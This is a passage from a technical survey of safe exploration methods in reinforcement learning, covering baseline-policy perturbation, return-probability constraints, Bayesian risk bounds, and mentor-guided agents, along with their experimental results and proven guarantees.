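The same example rules out low regret. Over T steps, the agent's expected regret is at least about T/2 in one of the two worlds, whether it opens a door or waits, so its average loss per step never shrinks. The regret bounds in the previous section avoid this because every episode starts afresh. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) considers agents that are certain to approach the best possible performance in every world they consider possible. It proves that such an agent has to keep trying everything, so every conceivable event eventually happens or becomes impossible to bring about. If the event is the agent's own destruction,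 the agent ends up either destroyed or unable to destroy itself.

Safe learning therefore requires dropping one of these assumptions. A designer could start the agent with a policy that already chooses safe actions, keep it in states from which it can always return, give it a signal that identifies danger in advance, or let it learn from someone else who tries the action first.

### Small changes to a safe policy

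García and Fernández's algorithm, PI-SRL, starts from a baseline policy that is safe but may be far from the best. The agent stores cases, each consisting of a state, an action and an estimated value. It treats a state as known if a stored state lies within a distance θ of it, and defines risk as

risk(s) = 0 if s is known, and 1 otherwise.

Risk here means unfamiliarity, so the agent can compute it without having encountered an error. The agent needs examples of safe behaviour instead of examples of harm.

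The agent begins by copying the baseline. In an unknown state, it lets the baseline choose the action and stores the result as a new case. Recording the baseline would not be enough by itself. García and Fernández stored 600,000 cases from 100 helicopter flights and had the agent repeat the action from the nearest stored state, but the helicopter kept crashing. They think that small copying errors added up until the helicopter reached states unlike any that had been stored.

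Once the copy is good enough, the agent adds random noise to its stored actions. The standard deviation σ of this noise is the risk parameter. If the noise carries the agent into an unknown state, the baseline takes over until the agent returns to a known one. The agent replaces a stored action only if the new one produced a positive TD error in an episode that earned nearly as much reward as the best so far. These replacements can gradually shift the region of known states towards better behaviour.

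In a simulated parking task, the agent made 500 attempts at each noise level σ, and García and Fernández averaged the results over ten repetitions. With σ at 0.0009, the car had no collisions, but it parked hardly better than the baseline. With σ at 0.09, it found a shorter route on the other side of an obstacle and earned the highest reward, but it had 78.8 collisions, about one in six attempts. With σ at 0.9, it had even more collisions and earned less. The other three tasks followed the same pattern. Low noise caused no helicopter crashes or bankruptcies, for example, but the noise levels that gave the best policies did.

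García and Fernández accept that PI-SRL is completely safe only if it stops after copying the baseline. They recommend starting with a tiny σ and raising it until the policy is good enough or the damage becomes too high. A designer who follows this advice must still allow some damage to find out where to stop.

The method also needs a baseline that is safe under the conditions the agent will face. When García and Fernández tripled the random disturbance to the car's steering, the car kept hitting the wall under a policy that had previously caused no collisions, even with σ at zero. In the helicopter task, starting from a policy that occasionally crashed led to more crashes during learning, though the agent still reached a near-optimal policy. Starting from one that crashed in nearly every episode also left the agent with a much poorer final policy.

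Finally, distance has to be a good indicator of danger. PI-SRL assumes that nearby states require similar actions and that similar actions have similar effects. This assumption fails at a cliff edge, where a few centimetres separate a safe step from a fall. If θ is too large, the agent treats states beyond the edge as known.

### Staying where return is possible

Most theories of exploration assume that the environment is ergodic, which means that the agent can get from any state to any other and so recover from every mistake. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, observe that most physical systems would break before they had explored much. They therefore turn the assumption into a constraint. The agent may explore only in ways that leave it a good chance of getting home:

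average over possible worlds of P(return home from wherever the agent stops) ≥ L.

L is the safety level. The agent may have to stop at any moment, as a helicopter must when its fuel runs low. The agent weights each possible world by how likely it believes that world to be.

The same return policy has to work across the worlds the agent considers possible. Suppose the agent can jump down into a valley with two paths, one leading home and the other to a dead end it can't leave. It knows this but doesn't know which path is which. A rule that only required each possible world to contain a way back would allow the jump. Moldovan and Abbeel's rule assigns the jump a 50% chance of return.

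Planning with the average of the possible worlds would also be a mistake. Suppose the only way home is up a step that the agent hasn't seen yet, and there is an 80% chance that the step is low enough to climb. If it is too high, every attempt will fail. In the average world, each attempt succeeds with probability 0.8 regardless of earlier failures, so an agent that keeps trying seems certain to get home.

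Deciding whether any policy meets the constraint is NP-hard, so the problem can't be solved exactly and efficiently in general. Moldovan and Abbeel instead plan with the average world and subtract a penalty for uncertainty. For a move that either always works or never works, with probability p that it works, the penalty is 2p(1 − p) per attempt. In the example, p is 0.8, so the penalty is 0.32. The agent makes 1.25 attempts on average in the average world, so its estimated chance of return is 1 − 1.25 × 0.32 = 0.6, while the true chance is 0.8. They prove that such estimates are never too high, but they can be too low. With L at 0.7, the agent would refuse this move even though it meets the requirement.

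They tested the method in a simulation of a rover on a real stretch of Martian terrain, two kilometres by one. The rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5 degrees, so it could easily enter a crater it couldn't leave. The table shows how much the rover reduced its uncertainty about the terrain, measured as entropy, in 15,000 steps.

| Required chance of return | Reduction in uncertainty |
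|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 |
| No requirement | 3,214 |

The rover without a safety requirement soon got stuck in a crater, so even the strictest requirement in the table let the rover learn more than twice as much. A requirement of 0.98 that the planner checked only in the average world did no better than no requirement. With a requirement of 1, safe exploration was impossible on this terrain. Planning each step took about six seconds at the 0.98 level, compared with under two seconds without a requirement.

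The method deals with irreversible harm by keeping the agent where it can probably undo its mistakes. The agent needs realistic beliefs about the terrain before it sets out, and a way to learn about a place before entering it. The rover had a satellite map and a simulated camera. If it had believed that soft sand was firm ground, it would have calculated a high chance of return and got stuck anyway. The algorithm also resets home to the agent's current position each time it plans, so the safety level applies to each plan and not to the whole journey. A robot that breaks a vase can still get home, so the constraint prevents such damage only if the description of the home state includes the vase.

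### What one place reveals about another

An agent can also learn about danger from places that resemble the dangerous one. In *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016), the agent starts from a set of states that the designer knows to be safe and assumes that safety varies smoothly across states. It tries new states and actions only if its earlier measurements imply that they are safe and it will be able to return. Under these assumptions, the algorithm provably explores everything the agent can safely reach, with less computation than Moldovan and Abbeel's method. An abrupt drop in otherwise level ground would violate the smoothness assumption, so the guarantee would no longer hold.

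*Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* (2020) uses analogies between actions in different states. The agent looks for safe actions that resemble the ones it will need to reach its goal. On the icy cliff grid, for example, it could measure how often it slips on ice far from the cliff before walking along the edge. With high probability, the agent stays safe while it learns a near-optimal policy, even if moves have random results. But the designer has to know which situations are analogous. If the ice is more slippery at the edge, the agent will underestimate its risk of falling.

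### Bayesian beliefs about the next few steps

*Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning* (Mitta, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2023) assumes that the agent can see nearby danger but doesn't know exactly where its moves will take it. The agent therefore only needs to learn how often it slips, and doesn't have to fall into a pit to learn that pits are bad. The method extends a 2022 workshop paper.

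For each action in each state, the agent keeps a count for every possible next state and adds one whenever that state follows. The initial counts represent its prior belief. If they are 12 for the intended square and 1 for each of four others, the agent initially estimates a 1/16 (6.25%) chance of slipping to any particular wrong square. Initial counts of 96 and 1 lower that estimate to 1% and also express more confidence, because it takes more observations to change the estimate substantially.

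From these beliefs, the agent estimates the probability of entering an unsafe state within the next few steps, assuming that it chooses the safest actions afterwards. It computes the mean of this risk and an approximate variance, and combines them into an upper bound:

upper bound = mean risk + √( variance × C/(1 − C) ).

Under the agent's beliefs, the true risk is below this bound with probability at least C, apart from errors in the approximation. Suppose one of the wrong squares next to the agent is a pit, and C is 0.8. For one step, the less confident prior gives a mean risk of 6.25% and a bound of 18%, while the more confident prior gives a mean of 1% and a bound of 3%.

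Ordinary Q-learning chooses only among actions whose bound is below a limit set by the designer. If no action qualifies, the agent takes the one with the lowest mean risk. The required confidence C falls towards zero as the agent revisits a state, so the rule becomes less strict.

Mitta and colleagues tested the method on a 20-by-20 grid, where the agent had to cross a narrow bridge and slipped on 4% of its moves. The table shows averages over ten agents with five actions each.

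| Initial belief about slipping | Risk limit | Episodes | Successful crossings | Entries into unsafe states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (all counts equal) | 33% | 500 | 404 | 54.2 |
| None (all counts equal) | 1% | 1,500 | 506 | 417.9 |
| Rough | 33% | 500 | 424 | 32.1 |
| Rough | 1% | 500 | 385 | 0.5 |
| Accurate | 1% | 500 | 407 | 14.4 |
| Accurate | 0.33% | 500 | 421 | 1.1 |
| Q-learning with a penalty | – | 1,500 | 415 | 990.5 |

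With the same 1% limit, agents with accurate beliefs entered unsafe states far more often than agents with rough beliefs. The rough prior overestimated the chance of slipping, so those agents kept one square farther from the danger. A mistaken belief can therefore make an agent safer if it overestimates the risk. All the priors in this experiment were either accurate or too cautious, so the results don't show what happens if an agent starts out believing it never slips.

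A strict limit did little to help agents with no initial knowledge. When such an agent first came near an unsafe square, every action exceeded the limit, so it picked one at random. If nothing bad happened, it then rated that action the safest and repeated it on every visit. One agent stood still beside the danger until it slipped. A strict limit could also keep agents with a better prior from succeeding. When Mitta and colleagues added diagonal moves, agents with the rough prior and the 1% limit crossed the bridge in only 17.6 of 500 episodes.

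The method fails if the danger is invisible, because the agent counts only unsafe states that it can see. The proof that the risk estimates converge to the true values also assumes that the agent tries every reachable action infinitely often. A cautious agent won't do this because it avoids actions that seem risky, and an agent can't do it if one of those actions destroys it.

### Planning for a world that turns fatal

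Some dangers are impossible for a designer to list or for an agent to see. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter describe an idealised agent that avoids these dangers by treating anything unprecedented as possibly fatal. The agent can ask a mentor, such as a human or a known-safe policy, to act in its place.

The agent starts with a prior probability for each of a possibly infinite list of world-models and updates these probabilities as it observes the world. At each step, it takes the most probable models until together they account for more than a share c of its belief. At c = 0.95, the models it ignores together hold less than 5% of its belief. It then finds the policy with the highest value in the worst of the models it kept, as in a robust Markov decision process, but here the models can depend on the entire history, and the agent doesn't have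 to visit failure states to build its set.

Because pessimism discourages exploration, the agent also estimates what the mentor could achieve. It samples one world-model and one model of the mentor according to its beliefs and computes the mentor's value in that world-model. The mentor chooses the next action if this value exceeds the agent's pessimistic value by more than a random margin, or if the agent's pessimistic value is zero.

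The safety proof uses a pair of worlds much like the two rooms. One is the true world. The other is a twin that is identical until some event E that has never happened, such as a particular kind of explosion, and gives zero reward forever afterwards. Before E happens, observations can't distinguish the two worlds, so the ratio of their probabilities stays fixed. If the twin is among the agent's top models, any plan that immediately causes E has a pessimistic value of zero. The agent then picks a different action if one has a positive pessimistic value, and otherwise lets the mentor choose.

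The twin stays among the top models if c is high enough, because the probability of the true world rarely falls far below its initial value. Writing w(E) for the prior probability of the twin, Cohen and Hutter's bound becomes

P(the agent ever causes E for the first time) ≤ (1 − c) / w(E).

The designer does not have to describe E or even think of it, but the agent must give the twin some probability from the start. If that probability, w(E), is one in a million, c = 0.99 gives a bound of 10,000, which guarantees nothing. To bring the bound below 1%, the designer would have to set c above 0.99999999. Cohen and Hutter suggest starting with a long period of mentor-led actions, which would raise the probability of the true world before the agent acts alone.

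They also prove that the agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor and that its probability of asking for help falls to zero. The agent can sometimes do better than the mentor. For example, if the mentor flips a fair coin between an action worth 1 and one worth 0.5, the agent learns to choose the better action more than half the time. However, the proofs don't bound how long this takes.

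The guarantee assumes that the agent's models of the world include the true one, that its models of the mentor include the mentor's actual policy, and that some of its world models match the true world until an unprecedented event occurs and then predict disaster. A class of models broad enough to make this plausible is too large to compute with, and Cohen and Hutter report no experiments. If the mentor causes a catastrophe, the event has a precedent, and the theorem no longer rules out the agent causing another like it. However, the mentor only has to avoid causing a catastrophe itself, which is easier to expect of a careful person than recognising in advance every dangerous plan a machine might make.

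### How often the agent has to ask

A mentor alone does not solve the problem if the agent has to learn when to stop asking for help. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) defines the payoff in each round as the chance of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent tries to maximise the product over all rounds. An agent that survives each round with probability 0.999 has a high average payoff but only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 rounds.

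Their first result is negative: in general, any algorithm either asks the mentor constantly or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. This can happen when the agent faces a long series of two-door rooms and the safe door follows no pattern, because the agent can't learn from the mentor's choice in one room which door is safe in the next. If it stops asking, its chance of getting through ten more rooms is about one in a thousand.

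If the safe door always has a green handle, the agent can learn which door is safe by asking the mentor a few questions. Plaut, Zhu and Russell therefore assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a class that an agent could learn if mistakes were harmless. Under that assumption, their algorithm's regret and the rate at which it asks for help both approach zero over time.

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend this to sequential tasks in which actions can have permanent consequences and the number of states is infinite. The agent never gets a reset, but it can ask a mentor for help and apply what it learns to similar states. They prove that its total regret and its total number of questions both grow more slowly than the number of steps. For example, if the number of questions grew with the square root of the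 number of steps, the agent would ask 100 times in its first 10,000 steps and 1,000 times in its first million. They suggest that this may be the first proof that an agent can earn high reward and become self-sufficient in an unknown, unbounded and high-stakes environment without resets.

The result quantifies how much help the agent needs to make up for having no examples of harm. In importance advising, the teacher decides when a hint matters, but here the agent has to recognise when it needs one. Like PI-SRL, it judges this by similarity to familiar states, so it could still enter a dangerous new state without a mentor's advice if that state closely resembles a familiar safe one.
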